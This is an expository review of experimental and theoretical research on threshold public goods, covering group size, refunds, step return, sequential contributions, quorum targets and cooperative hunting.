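Many goods have a limit beyond which further contributions add nothing. Capraro and Barcelo (2015), in *Group Size Effect on Cooperation in One-Shot Social Dilemmas II*, proposed that such limits could reconcile conflicting findings on how group size affects cooperation. In earlier experiments, they had found that larger groups cooperate more if each member's benefit from full cooperation grows with the group, and less if that benefit stays fixed. If the benefit grows at first and then levels off, cooperation should be highest in groups of intermediate size.

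The researchers tested this online with 1,195 people, who each decided once whether to contribute 10 cents. Each of the first ten contributors added 5 cents to everyone's payoff, and further contributors added nothing. Since a contribution always returned less to the contributor than it cost, the game was a social dilemma without a coordination problem. They randomly assigned people to one of 12 group sizes, from 3 to 100.

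Cooperation was highest in groups of 15. The two fitted lines rise by about 22 percentage points between 3 and 15 members and fall by about 15 points between 15 and 100. The evidence for a peak is weaker than these lines suggest. Capraro and Barcelo put the break between the lines at 15 because they had observed the highest cooperation there, which makes it easier to find a rise on one side and a fall on the other. A standard test for a single smooth hump was not significant.

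A lower contribution rate in a large group is also not necessarily a failure. Only ten contributors are useful, so the ideal rate is two thirds in a group of 15 and one tenth in a group of 100. Someone who wants to help the others has less reason to contribute in the larger group, because ten other people will probably contribute anyway.

In *Group size effects and critical mass in public goods games*, Pereda, Capraro and Sánchez (2019) repeated the test with the same people in groups of different sizes. Of the 200 Spanish volunteers they recruited, 107 finished. The volunteers made one decision every two weeks and did not learn the results until the end. Returns flattened after 10 contributors for half of them and after 20 for the rest. If the flattening caused the peak, the peak should have occurred in larger groups when returns flattened after 20.

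Cooperation increased with group size without peaking, and the point at which returns flattened made no difference. About half of the participants never contributed and just under a tenth always did, so only a minority could have been responding to group size.

This experiment does not settle the matter, because everyone played in the largest group first and the smallest last, so a tendency to give less over the months would look like a positive effect of group size. The groups also had at most 40 members, and the decline in the earlier experiment would amount to only 4 percentage points between groups of 15 and 40, which would be easy to miss in a sample of 107 people. But Pereda and colleagues did test directly whether changing the limit changes behaviour, and found no sign that it does.

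## What decides whether a group reaches the threshold?

In the experiments described here, some groups never reached the threshold in 25 rounds, and one reached it in 23. Much of the difference comes from how much the good is worth relative to its cost and from what happens to people's contributions when the group falls short.

### Step return and net reward

Researchers summarise the value of a step-level good in two ways. Suppose N people each receive V tokens if their contributions reach a threshold of T tokens. The step return is the group's total benefit divided by the total contributions needed:

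step return = (N × V) / T

The net reward is what the good is worth to each member, minus an equal share of its cost:

net reward = V − T/N

In the five-person example with a threshold of three contributors, 30 tokens of contributions produce 30 tokens for each person, so the step return is 150/30 = 5. An equal share of the cost is 6 tokens, so the net reward is 30 − 6 = 24. The average payoff rises by the same amount, from 10 to 34, when the group goes from no contributors to exactly three.

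The two measures can change independently. If the good were worth 60 tokens to each member and required 60 tokens in contributions, the step return would still be 5, but the net reward would double to 48.

When people can give any amount, equal shares that just reach the threshold are an equilibrium as long as the step return is at least 1. Nobody contributing is usually an equilibrium too. Equilibrium theory doesn't predict which of the two a group will reach, so it gives no reason to expect a step return of 8 to work better than one of 1.5, but in practice it works much better.

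### Ten players, many rewards

Cadsby and Maynes (1999), in *Voluntary provision of threshold public goods with continuous contributions*, ran 45 sessions with students at two Canadian universities. The same ten people played together throughout a session, which lasted 25 rounds, or 14 in a few early sessions. Each person received 10 tokens per round, and the group needed 25, 50 or 75 tokens to get the good. When a group missed the threshold, contributors got their tokens back in sessions with a money-back guarantee and lost them in the others.

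The table covers the 25-round sessions in which the threshold was 50 and players could give any amount. It lists each session separately.

| Reward to each player | Step return | Average total in last five rounds, no refund | Rounds at or above threshold, no refund | Average total in last five rounds, refund | Rounds at or above threshold, refund |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.5 | 1.5 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 49 | 7 |
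| 11 | 2.2 | 33, 10, 32 | 2, 1, 6 | 48 | 5 |
| 20 | 4 | 48, 7 | 9, 1 | 53 | 11 |
| 30 | 6 | 6, 51 | 1, 11 | 50 | 15 |
| 40 | 8 | 49, 51 | 9, 15 | – | – |

Without a refund, contributions fell to zero when the reward was 7.5 tokens, although an equal share of the cost was 5. When the reward was 40, both groups stayed close to the threshold until the end. At rewards in between, groups with identical payoffs behaved very differently. At a reward of 30, one group reached the threshold 11 times and the other once. In the unsuccessful group, one player never gave anything and another averaged 0.36 tokens per round.

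A refund kept contributions near the threshold even at the lowest reward, but a group gets a step-level good only if it reaches the threshold. The group with a reward of 7.5 averaged 47 tokens over the session and got the good in just 7 of 25 rounds. Cadsby and Maynes suggest that players with a refund still try to get away with giving a little less, but that the refund keeps the others from giving up when this happens, because in a near miss they lose only the benefit they would have gained.

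Some groups also reached an equilibrium and then left it. After a group had hit the threshold exactly, players sometimes reduced their contributions, especially if some members were contributing more than others. Cadsby and Maynes interpreted this as an attempt to make the others contribute more.

The refund raised contributions most when the threshold was high. In the last five rounds, it raised average contributions by about 60 tokens at a threshold of 75, by about 24 at 50, and by an amount too small to distinguish from chance at 25. Without a refund, groups with the same net reward succeeded less often as the threshold rose. With a net reward of 15 tokens, the group that needed 25 tokens succeeded in 16 of 25 rounds, the two that needed 50 succeeded in 9 and 1, and the group that needed 75 never did. With a refund and the same net reward, the groups that needed 50 and 75 succeeded in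 11 and 10 rounds. This fits Cadsby and Maynes's explanation that a higher threshold forces people to risk more tokens, and that a refund removes the risk.

### All or nothing

In 12 of the 45 sessions, players had to give all 10 tokens or none. They reached the 50-token threshold less often than players who could choose an amount. In the sessions without refunds and with rewards between 11 and 30, no all-or-nothing group succeeded in more than three rounds. Groups that could choose any amount gave about 11 tokens more in the last five rounds, averaged over the sessions with a threshold of 50 and allowing for the reward and the refund. *Provision of step-level public goods with continuous contribution* (Suleiman and Rapoport, 1992), a study of 12 groups of five, also found that people gave more when they could choose an amount.

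When players can choose how much to give, an equal share is an obvious target. If the threshold is 50, each of ten players can give 5. In the sessions that ended close to the threshold, 45% of players gave exactly the equal share in the first round. By the last five rounds, only 24% did, because many had adjusted their contributions to what the others were giving. The all-or-nothing game has no equally obvious target, because five of the ten players must give everything to reach the threshold and there are 252 possible sets of five.

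Players' uncertainty about whether they are decisive explains part of the all-or-nothing results. A player is decisive when exactly four of the other nine contribute, and the chance of this is at most 26%. Since contributing costs 10 tokens, it can raise a player's expected earnings only if the reward is above about 38. At rewards of 11, 20 and 30, players who cannot tell who will contribute should therefore all keep their tokens, and the groups did mostly fail. At a reward of 85, in the better mixed equilibrium, each player contributes 65% of the time and the group succeeds in about 90% of rounds. The one group that played with this reward succeeded in 23 of 25 rounds (92%). The theory is less accurate at a reward of 40, where it implies success in about 60% of rounds but the two groups succeeded in 36% and 28%.

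### Which measure predicts success?

In 2000 Rachel Croson and Melanie Marks proposed the step return as the counterpart of the MPCR for threshold goods. They combined the results of earlier experiments and then ran their own, in which groups of five had 55 tokens each, a threshold of 125 and a money-back guarantee. The groups reached the threshold in 33% of rounds with a step return of 1.2, 59% with a step return of 2 and 63% with a step return of 3, according to Alberti and Cartwright's *Does the Endowment of Contributors Make a Difference in Threshold Public Games?* (2010). Croson and Marks concluded that people respond to the step return much as they respond to the MPCR in a linear game.

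Cadsby and Maynes had instead stressed the net reward. But when they raised the threshold and held the net reward constant, the step return fell. At a net reward of 15, the step return was 7 at the lowest threshold, 4 at the middle one and 3 at the highest. Part of the apparent effect of the threshold may therefore have been an effect of the step return.

The two teams settled the question with an adversarial collaboration, published in 2008, in which researchers who disagree design a test together. Twenty groups of five played for 25 rounds with 55 tokens each and a money-back guarantee. The table gives the success rates that Alberti and Cartwright report.

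| Threshold | Reward to each player | Step return | Net reward | Rounds in which groups succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 220 | 69 | 1.6 | 25 | 30% |
| 125 | 50 | 2 | 25 | 44% |
| 65 | 38 | 2.9 | 25 | 79% |
| 65 | 26 | 2 | 13 | 54% |
| 220 | 88 | 2 | 44 | 54% |

In the first three rows the net reward is always 25, and success rises steeply with the step return. In the second, fourth and fifth rows the step return is always 2, and more than tripling the net reward makes no consistent difference to success. The teams concluded that the step return was the best predictor overall. The net reward had a smaller effect, which changed direction during the game. A high net reward made success less likely among inexperienced players and more likely among experienced ones.

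With only four groups per row, small differences in the table mean little. The game in the second row is now standard, and Alberti and Cartwright list success rates for it from several experiments, including their own, that range from 44% to 63% even though the payoffs were identical. Variation of this size could explain the gap between 44% and 54% in the table, but not the rise from 30% to 79%.

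The step return also helps explain why two earlier experiments appeared to contradict each other about the effect of raising the threshold. Suleiman and Rapoport kept the reward constant as they raised the threshold, so both the step return and the net reward fell, and groups succeeded less often. Isaac, Schmidtz and Walker's 1989 game paid a constant return on all contributions once the group reached the threshold. According to Cadsby and Maynes, groups in that experiment with a money-back guarantee succeeded much more often at higher thresholds than at lower ones. The step return was 1.2 at every threshold, so it cannot account for the improvement. Cadsby and Maynes attributed it to the net reward, which rose from 5.4 to 12.4 tokens.

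### How much people have to give

Neither measure accounts for how much money people have. Alberti and Cartwright tested whether this matters in an experiment with 120 students in groups of five. Every group played 25 rounds with a step return of 2 and a money-back guarantee.

| Endowment | Equal share of the cost | Rounds in which groups succeeded | Success in last five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
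| 55 | 50 | 71% | 76% |
| 30 | 25 | 65% | 72% |
| 55 | 25 | 50% | 35% |
| 70 | 25 | 60% | 72% |
| 55 | 10 | 70% | 72% |

Success was lowest in the middle of the table, although Alberti and Cartwright had expected richer groups to do better. When each person must give nearly everything, as in the first row, the group misses the threshold if anyone free rides. Four players who gave all their tokens would raise 220 of the 250 needed, so the fifth had to give at least 30. When the equal share is small, as in the last row, players can free ride but save little by doing so. In the middle row, a player could give nothing, save 25 tokens and still hope that the other four would make up the difference.

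The middle groups gave an average of 124.7 tokens, nearly enough to reach the threshold of 125. But their totals swung above and below it, so they wasted tokens in some rounds and missed the public good in others. Totals varied much less for groups in the first two rows and the last row.

Each row has only four or five groups, and the difference between the middle row and the two best rows over the whole session falls just short of statistical significance. The difference is clearer in the last five rounds.

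Unequal endowments also make coordination harder. Rapoport and Suleiman (1993), in *Incremental contribution in step-level public goods games with asymmetric players*, found that groups with unequal endowments got the good less often than groups with equal ones. Kas and colleagues found a similar pattern in their lakeside firms experiment, where unequal groups avoided the penalty less and less often.

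### Why a refund should be enough

In theory, a money-back guarantee should do more than it did in these experiments. Bagnoli and Lipman (1989), in *Provision of Public Goods*, analysed neighbours who each offer any amount of money towards a streetlight. If the offers cover the cost, the neighbours get the light. Otherwise, they get their money back. Bagnoli and Lipman proved that when the light is worth more than it costs, the neighbours get it in every equilibrium that meets a certain standard of plausibility.

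Without that standard, the game has bad equilibria. Suppose the light costs 10 tokens and is worth 6 to each of two neighbours. If one offers nothing, the other would have to pay all 10 for something worth 6, so both offering nothing is a Nash equilibrium, even with refunds.

Game theorists often exclude fragile equilibria by asking whether each player's choice would still be best if the others occasionally made mistakes. An equilibrium that survives some small chance of mistakes is called a perfect equilibrium. This test does not exclude the equilibrium in which both neighbours offer nothing. If one neighbour's mistakes are almost always to offer the full 10 tokens, the light appears without the other's help, and offering nothing is still best for the other.

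Bagnoli and Lipman therefore added a step. Before considering mistakes, they removed every choice that another choice dominates, meaning that the other choice is never worse and sometimes better. This happens in two stages:

1. Offering more than 6 is dominated, because the player could end up paying more than the light is worth. Neither neighbour should do it, even by mistake.
2. If the other neighbour offers less than 6, any offer below 4 is certain to fail. An offer slightly above 4 costs nothing if it fails, and it succeeds if the other offer is high enough. Low offers are therefore dominated too.

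Each neighbour now offers more than 4. If the two offers fell short of 10, either neighbour could gain by making up the difference, since they would still pay less than 6. In the remaining equilibria, the offers add up to exactly 10. The second stage depends on the refund because, without it, a failed offer of 4.5 costs more than a failed offer of 1, so low offers are not dominated.

The proof also assumes that everyone knows what the light is worth to everyone else, which real neighbours rarely do. Bagnoli and Lipman argued that a small amount of uncertainty would not change the result much, but that greater uncertainty could lead people to offer less and risk losing the light.

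Mark Bagnoli and Michael McKee tested the result in 1991. According to Alberti and Cartwright, groups of five reached the threshold in 86% of rounds and a group of ten in 64%, both with a step return of 2. Both rates are above the 40% to 60% that is usual in such games. Cadsby and Maynes pointed out two limits of the experiment. Several groups played in the same room and could compare their contributions, so they may have been competing, and no groups played without a refund.

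The theory predicts that groups will always reach the threshold, so even a success rate of 86% is lower than predicted. The proof applies only once players are in equilibrium, and there are infinitely many ways to split the cost. A group of ten that needs 50 tokens has to settle on one split without talking, while each player would prefer a smaller share.

### What happens to the surplus

A group can also contribute more than the threshold requires. Marks and Croson (1998), in *Alternative rebate rules in the provision of a threshold public good*, compared three rules for handling the surplus. Under the first, the extra money is wasted. Under the second, contributors get it back in proportion to what they gave. Under the third, called a utilization rebate, it buys more of a public good. Their example was a New York power company that asked customers in 1995 to pay extra for a green energy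 project. Under the third rule, the company might spend any surplus on planting trees.

Contributors who give too much lose the most under the first rule and the least under the third. Accordingly, Marks and Croson found that people gave the most under the third rule and the least under the first. But groups reached the threshold about equally often under all three. The extra contributions mostly added to the surplus, which is useful only if the organiser can spend it on something else worthwhile.

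### Refunds in a real fundraising campaign

List and Lucking-Reiley (2002), in *The Effects of Seed Money and Refunds on Charitable Giving*, tested refunds outside the laboratory. They wrote to 3,000 households in central Florida, asking for money for a new environmental research centre at a university. They asked each of six groups of 500 households to pay for a different $3,000 computer, and told them how much of the price the centre had already raised (the seed money). They promised half the households a refund if their group missed its target, and told the rest that the centre would instead spend the money on other operating costs.

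| Seed money | Still needed | Raised without a refund | Raised with a refund |
|---|---|---|---|
| $300 | $2,700 | $202 | $379 |
| $1,000 | $2,000 | $805 | $863 |
| $2,000 | $1,000 | $1,485 | $1,775 |

The refund raised total giving by 21%. About the same share of households gave with a refund as without one, but their gifts were larger. The estimate depends heavily on a single $250 gift, which makes up most of the difference in the last row. No other gift exceeded $100. Without the $250 gift, the overall increase would be 11%.

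The refund made no difference to whether a group reached its target. With the two smaller amounts of seed money, groups failed with or without a refund, and with the largest they succeeded either way. The centre ended up with less from the refund groups, $1,775 compared with $2,492, because it had to return the money of the two refund groups that failed.

Refunds mattered less here than in the laboratory because a gift still helped the centre when the group missed its target. Each donor was also one of 500 and so had little chance of being decisive.

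Seed money had a much larger effect, increasing gifts more than fivefold between the first row and the last. The economist James Andreoni had predicted an increase, arguing that a large enough head start removes the equilibrium in which nobody gives. But a refund should also remove that equilibrium, so seed money should have no further effect when there is a refund. Seed money worked as well with a refund as without, so List and Lucking-Reiley doubted Andreoni's explanation. They also discuss the possibility that donors take early gifts as a sign that the charity is a good one.

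### Fear and greed

People have two selfish reasons to keep their money in a step-level game. Their contribution may be wasted if the group falls short, and they can free ride if it succeeds. Psychologists call these reasons fear and greed. A refund when the group falls short removes only the fear. An organiser could remove the greed by making everyone who kept their tokens pay once the group succeeds.

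In the five-person example with a threshold of three, the rules change a player's payoff as follows:

| Rule | Contribute, group fails | Keep, group fails | Contribute, group succeeds | Keep, group succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0 | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| No fear (refund) | 10 | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| No greed (everyone pays if the group succeeds) | 0 | 10 | 30 | 30 |

A refund helps a pessimistic group start contributing, while removing greed helps an optimistic group keep contributing. Suppose each of the other four players contributes with the same probability. With a refund, a player does better to contribute if that probability is below two thirds, and to let the others pay if it is above. Without greed, a player does better to contribute if the probability is above one third, and contributing becomes safer as the others contribute more.

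Rapoport and Eshed-Levy (1989), in *Provision of step-level public goods*, compared the effects of fear and greed in 12 groups of five people. Each person contributed their whole endowment or nothing, and the good needed three contributors. Each group played the ordinary game, a version without fear and a version without greed. Both motives reduced contributions, but greed reduced them more.

Dawes, Orbell and colleagues (1986), in *Organizing Groups for Collective Action*, also distinguished the temptation to free ride from the risk of being "suckered". Adding a refund to List and Lucking-Reiley's game increased contributions, but not by a statistically significant amount, which fits the finding that the temptation to free ride matters more. The much larger effect of refunds in Cadsby and Maynes's sessions probably reflects repetition. In a game of 25 rounds, players who lose their tokens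 a few times stop giving, which raises the risk for the others. This cannot happen in a single round.

### Naming the contributors

A group that can talk may not need refunds. *The Minimal Contributing Set as a Solution to Public Goods Problems* (van de Kragt, Orbell and Dawes, 1983) reports experiments in which each person could give a fixed amount, and the group received the good if enough people gave. Groups that could discuss the problem first worked out exactly how many contributors they needed and named who would contribute. These groups always got the good, with almost no waste. Groups that could not talk failed 35% of the time, and slightly over half of those that succeeded had more contributors than they needed.

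The silent groups did about as well as players in the better mixed equilibrium of the five-person example, who fail 28% of the time and overshoot in about half of their successes. The payoffs differed, so the match may be partly a coincidence.

Van de Kragt and colleagues call the members a group chooses as contributors a minimal contributing set. They suggest that it works because each member knows that the good depends on them and that the other members are in the same position. In the five-person example, each of the three named contributors would lose 20 tokens by backing out. Fear is low because the other two have the same reason to contribute, and greed gives no reason to back out because nobody else will step in. Discussion also lets the group settle on one of the ten equally good trios, which team reasoning could not do.

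The members had to trust one another to be reasonable, but they didn't need enforceable promises. Van de Kragt and colleagues acknowledged that this trust becomes harder as groups grow, although they thought groups could adapt. If each named contributor is independently 95% likely to contribute, a set of three succeeds 86% of the time, but a set of twenty succeeds only 36%. A large group could protect itself by naming a few extra people, but then nobody in the set would be certain that the good depended on their contribution.

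## What changes when people contribute in turn or the good comes in several steps?

When people contribute in turn, as they often do in fundraising drives and petitions, each can see how much the group has already contributed. Oliver and colleagues based their theory of the critical mass on contributions made in turn. The critical mass is the small part of a group that makes large contributions while most members do little or nothing.

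People in this model differ in how much they value the finished good and how much they can give. They know the production function and the total so far, and each contributes if doing so immediately adds more to their own benefit than it costs. Taking turns changes nothing if returns are linear, but if the production function is curved, each contribution changes the value of the next one.

### The same five people on two curves

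In this example, five people value the same good differently, and contributing costs each of them 10 tokens. Returns accelerate, with the five successive contributions supplying 2/30, 3/30, 5/30, 8/30 and 12/30 of the good's value. The table shows what each contribution would be worth to the person making it.

| Person | Value of the finished good | 1st contribution | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
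| Ana | 180 | 12 | 18 | 30 | 48 | 72 |
| Ben | 120 | 8 | 12 | 20 | 32 | 48 |
| Cara | 75 | 5 | 7.5 | 12.5 | 20 | 30 |
| Dan | 45 | 3 | 4.5 | 7.5 | 12 | 18 |
| Eve | 30 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 8 | 12 |

Only Ana gains by contributing first. Once she has contributed, Ben gains by contributing next, then Cara, Dan and Eve in turn, and the group gets the whole good. Ana is the critical mass. If the good were worth only 120 tokens to her, nobody would start, even though the finished good would be worth 390 tokens to the group and cost 50.

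When returns decelerate, the same figures apply in reverse order. Ana's row becomes 72, 48, 30, 18 and 12, and Eve's becomes 12, 8, 5, 3 and 2. Anyone would now gain by going first. If Ana, Ben and Cara contribute in that order, a fourth contribution is worth only 4.5 tokens to Dan and 3 to Eve, so they free ride and the group stops at three contributions.

If Eve goes first instead, followed by Dan, Cara, Ben and Ana, all five contribute, because each contribution is worth at least 12 tokens to the person making it. The two extra contributions cost 20 tokens and are worth 75 to the group. The least interested people will contribute only early, when contributions are more productive, so the group does best if the most interested people contribute later.

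Oliver and colleagues found the same effect in simulations of 1,000 people. When the group had about as much money as the good required, letting the most interested give first cut total contributions by up to 20–30%, compared with the opposite order. The most interested usually do give first. In their example, the heavy computer users in a sociology department buy the basic software that everyone needs, leaving them less money for the specialised programs that only they would pay for. Donors who promise to match other people's gifts avoid this problem because they make the less interested give first.

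Steeply decelerating returns can also leave a group with more willing contributors than it needs. Suppose the first $10,000 for the threatened school's lawyer raises the chance of saving it to 90%, and the next $10,000 raises it only to 92%. In one of Oliver and colleagues' examples, 630 of the 1,000 homeowners would gain by contributing toward the first $10,000, but none would gain by contributing toward the second. If each of them could give $100, the 630 could raise $63,000, but the group would use only $10,000 of it. Oliver and colleagues expected such groups to get the good anyway, because the most interested members often pay, or members take turns from one project to the next.

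### Paying the start-up cost

Accelerating returns are harder to exploit, because the first contributions add the least. How much each person can contribute matters more here than when returns decelerate. Someone who valued the good at 60 tokens but could make all five contributions alone would gain 10 by doing so. Ben, who values it at 120 but can make only one contribution, would lose 2 by going first. Similarly, a developer who owned 50 of the 1,000 homes near the school would stand to lose $1 million, so would gain by paying the whole $100,000 legal bill.

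Groups without such a person have two other ways to start. One is for somebody to contribute because they expect others to follow. Ben would lose 2 tokens on his own contribution, but if it led the other four to contribute, he would be 110 tokens better off. Oliver and colleagues think this is why people organise fundraising drives and long-shot political campaigns, but note that many new activists are disappointed.

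The other way is an agreement that nobody pays unless everyone does. In their example, a homeowner, Jones, can give $10,000, which raises the chance of saving the school by only 1.56 percentage points on a steeply accelerating curve. Jones would have to value the school at more than $641,026 to give this alone. If the agreement brings total contributions to $100,000, which makes success certain, Jones needs to value the school at only a little over $10,000. Like a money-back guarantee, the agreement removes the risk of paying for a project that too few others support.

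An S-shaped curve makes it hard first to get contributions started and then to reach the maximum. The most interested people pay the start-up cost, and the less interested join once the curve steepens. Contributions then stop short of the maximum because the people who would have paid for the flat stretch at the end have already given.

The model's main weakness is its assumption that people consider only the immediate return. In the decelerating example, Eve contributes first in the best order. But if she refuses, Dan, Cara, Ben and Ana would each still gain by contributing in that order. Eve would then get 28 tokens without paying, instead of 20 after paying, so she should refuse if she can foresee this. Oliver and colleagues recognised that decelerating returns encourage this kind of manoeuvring, but their formal model leaves it out.

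*The Dynamics and Dilemmas of Collective Action* (Heckathorn, 1996) treats collective action as a series of different games. Accelerating returns produce an assurance game, in which members need to trust one another, while in chicken they bargain over who gives way. Heckathorn's example is the split in many social movements, where purists accuse pragmatists of selling out and pragmatists say that the purists' refusal to compromise will ruin the movement. A movement whose returns follow an S-shaped curve may therefore have to build trust at the start and settle arguments about sacrifice later.

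### Taking turns to reach a step

When a good comes in one step that needs three contributors, nobody starts if people look only at the immediate return, because the first two contributions add nothing. If people look ahead, contributing in turn gets the good provided. In the five-person example, the first two players can free ride by keeping their tokens, because they know that each of the last three will then be decisive and will contribute.

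An experiment by Ido Erev and Amnon Rapoport, published in 1990, fits this reasoning. It also used groups of five in which three had to contribute. Groups got the good more often when players learned only how many before them had refused than when they learned only how many had contributed. After two refusals, the remaining three players know that all of them must contribute for the group to get the good. A player who learns only that two others have contributed can still think that somebody later might supply the third contribution.

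In *Simultaneous and Sequential Contributions to Step-level Public Goods*, Hans-Theo Normann and Holger Rau tested the effect of contributing in turn in an experiment with 160 students in Frankfurt. Two players had €10 each. If they gave at least €12 in total, each received €10, and if they gave less, they lost what they had given. Some sessions added a second step, in which a total of €18 brought each player another €5. Each student played ten rounds with changing partners and was paid for one of those rounds.

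| Order and number of steps | Pairs that reached €12 | Pairs that reached €18 | Average contribution | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous, one step | 64% | – | €5.22 | €11.21 |
| Simultaneous, two steps | 59% | 6% | €5.99 | €10.30 |
| In turn, one step | 75% | – | €4.96 | €12.56 |
| In turn, two steps | 86% | 17% | €6.07 | €13.32 |

Taking turns helped because the second player knew exactly how much the pair still needed. It also gave the first player an advantage. A purely selfish second player who sees a contribution of €2 can contribute the remaining €10 and break even, so a selfish first player should contribute €2 and end up with €18, leaving the partner with €10. Many second players refused such deals. When the good had only one step, second players gave nothing in 19% of rounds.

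Normann and Rau predicted these refusals accurately with a model in which people dislike unequal payoffs. According to the model, 21% of second players would complete the step after a gift of €2, but all would after a gift of €6. First players would therefore earn the most by giving €6, but only a little over a third did so.

Taking turns does not help with every production function. *Sequential versus Simultaneous Contributions to Public Goods* (2009) reports a two-person experiment in which taking turns reduced total contributions to a good with no step. In such a game, the first player can give little and leave the second to supply most of the good, and the second has no reason to make up the whole difference. With a step, a low first contribution leaves more for the second player to give, but the pair still needs the same total to reach the step.

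The linear game gives people even less reason to contribute early, because the last person to give always loses by it. In *Voluntary Contributions by Consent or Dissent*, Tan, Breitmoser and Bolle (2010) let groups of three adjust their pledges until nobody wanted to change. When pledges started at zero and could only rise, players pledged a lot in the early games, but pledges fell toward zero as they gained experience, as theory predicts.

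When pledges started at the maximum and could only fall, experienced players kept them high. With an MPCR of 0.4, three contributors each get back 1.2 tokens for every token they put in, but two would get back only 0.8. If one player withdraws, the other two should follow, so the first gains nothing by withdrawing. The rule therefore gives a linear good the incentives of a step that needs all three players. With an MPCR above 0.5, two contributors would still profit without the third, so theory predicts some free riding, but pledges stayed high there too.

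### Why a second step can make things worse

In Normann and Rau's experiment, the second step raised contributions but did not reliably help pairs reach the first. The increment rule explains why pairs rarely reached the €18 needed for the second step. Nobody could give more than €10, so both players had to give at least €8. Either could then give €6 less and lose only the €5 from the second step. For example, if both give €9, each ends up with €16, but a player who gives €3 instead gets €17.

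Some players aimed for the second step anyway. If one gives €9 and the other €6, the total is €15, which wastes €3. In the simultaneous game, the share of pairs whose total was either zero or exactly on a step fell from 49% to 17% with the second step. Normann and Rau conclude that the second step lowered payoffs, but this happened only in the simultaneous game. When players took turns, average payoffs rose by €0.76, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. A second player who saw a gift of €9 could land exactly on a step by giving €3, for a total of €12, or €9, for a total of €18.

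In an experiment by Chewning, Coller and Laury with groups of five, adding a lower step that one person could reach alone reduced contributions, as the increment rule predicts. Contributions fell even more sharply when the good also had higher steps that no equilibrium reached. Distant steps encouraged people to give in the other experiment but not in this one.

### Starting with small thresholds

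Steps can also follow one another over time. In *One Step at a Time*, Asher, Casaburi and colleagues (2008) had groups of four play ten rounds, each with its own contribution threshold. Each player had 25 points per round. If the group reached the threshold, each player received 0.4 points for every point the group had contributed. Otherwise, the contributions were lost. Some groups faced thresholds that rose from 10 to 100, others faced the same thresholds in reverse, and others faced a threshold of 55 in every round.

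Asher and colleagues describe giving nothing as the equilibrium, but because the step return is 1.6, equal contributions that just meet the threshold are also an equilibrium.

The order of the thresholds made the most difference in the middle of the range. Groups with rising thresholds reached the threshold of 60 nearly 60% of the time, compared with 10% for groups with falling thresholds. Both had played for about the same time, since the rising groups faced this threshold in the sixth round and the falling groups in the fifth. But the falling groups had started with a threshold that required every player to give everything, and had mostly failed. Asher and colleagues think early success builds trust and early failure destroys it.

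Everyone played three sets of ten rounds, with new partners each time. Players who had just faced rising thresholds gave about 50% more in the first three rounds of a constant-threshold game than those who had faced falling ones. They also earned less in those rounds, because their new groups often missed the threshold. The advantage of rising thresholds was largest in the first set and had disappeared by the third. Many of the differences at particular thresholds were not statistically significant, so the experiment gives stronger evidence that players' past experience affects contributions than of how large the effect is.

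### Throwing away output to create a step

A target such as a committee's quorum creates a step, but nobody contributing is usually still an equilibrium. Myatt and Wallace analysed which equilibrium a group would play most of the time if its members kept revising their choices. In their model, one randomly chosen person at a time reconsiders whether to contribute. People usually choose what is better for them but sometimes make mistakes, and a mistake is rarer the more the person would lose by it.

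Suppose the good in the five-person example has decelerating returns and is worth 12, 20, 25, 28 or 30 tokens to each member, depending on how many contribute. If contributing costs 9 tokens, only one person contributes, because a second contribution would add only 8 tokens for the person making it. Now suppose the group discards the good unless at least two people contribute. A group with no contributors stays that way until somebody contributes by mistake, losing 9 tokens. A second person then gains 11 by joining. Once two people contribute, neither quits except by mistake, which loses that person 11 tokens. Mistakes with larger losses are rarer, so the group spends more time with two contributors than with none. The group's net benefit is 82 tokens with two contributors, compared with 51 with one contributor when there is no such requirement.

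A target of three would be worse than no target, because the group would spend most of its time with no contributors and no public good. Two people would have to contribute by mistake, losing 18 tokens between them, before a third gained by joining. Once three were contributing, a single mistake costing 16 tokens would start the group back toward zero.

When mistakes are rare, a target therefore works if one member's benefit exceeds everyone's combined cost, which is also the condition for risk dominance. A target of two contributors meets this condition because the good is worth 20 tokens to each member and costs 18 in total, but a target of three does not, because the good is worth 25 and costs 27. If everyone values a linear good equally and its MPCR is below 1, no target can meet the condition, because one member's benefit is always less than the total cost.

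In Myatt and Wallace's example, each of four people values the good at the square root of total contributions, and each unit contributed costs half a token. Without a target they give 1 unit in total, for a net group benefit of 3.5. The best target is 4, which raises the net benefit to 6. The group would gain most, about 7.7, if everyone gave the maximum, for a total of 10, but an organiser who set the target at 10 would probably end up with nothing.

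They also proved that it is never best to discard only part of the output at a given level of contributions. Discarding some of it makes that level less attractive, so the group spends less time there. The loss from discarding the rest is then smaller, so if any of the output is worth discarding, all of it is.

The same arithmetic applies to goods that naturally come in a single step, which Myatt and Wallace (2008) studied in *When does one bad apple spoil the barrel?* In the five-person example, where the good is worth 30 tokens and contributing costs 10, a group would usually get a good that needed one or two contributors and usually fail to get one that needed four or five.

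The theory has practical limits. If people make mistakes often enough, a group does better without a target, because with one it would keep discarding output. If mistakes are very rare, a group may take so long to move between equilibria that its starting point matters more than where it would eventually settle.

The threat to discard output must also be credible. If four members turn up to a committee that needs five, they would rather make a decision than waste the afternoon. Bengt Holmström argued in 1982 that a team cannot be trusted to throw away its own output, so it needs an outsider to enforce the rule. A quorum in the committee's constitution could take the outsider's place, as long as the members who turn up cannot waive it.

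## Is collective hunting a step-level good?

In the *Discourse on Inequality* (1755), the philosopher Jean-Jacques Rousseau imagined early people hunting a deer together. Each hunter knew that the hunt would fail unless he stayed at his post. But if a hare ran past, he would chase it, and after catching it he would hardly care that his companions had lost their deer. The deer is a step-level good that requires every hunter to contribute, so the hunt is an assurance game.

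Biologists often describe real hunts in similar terms. Boza and Számadó (2010) write in *Beneficial laggards* that it takes about four to seven lions working together to catch difficult prey, and they give the minimum crew of a whaling boat as a human example. De Jaegher (2020) uses predators that must encircle their prey as an example of a threshold in *High thresholds encouraging the evolution of cooperation in threshold public-good games*. Both papers present models rather than field data. Field biologists have counted hunters and kills, and in most of their data success rises gradually with the number of hunters and then levels off.

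### What a hunter gains by joining

Hunters have to divide a kill, unlike the light from a lighthouse. Suppose a carcass provides M kilograms of meat and N animals share it equally. If a member of the group gets a share whether or not it hunts, it gains by joining the hunt when:

increase in the chance of a kill × (M/N) > cost of joining

The cost includes the energy spent and the risk of injury, both expressed in kilograms of meat.

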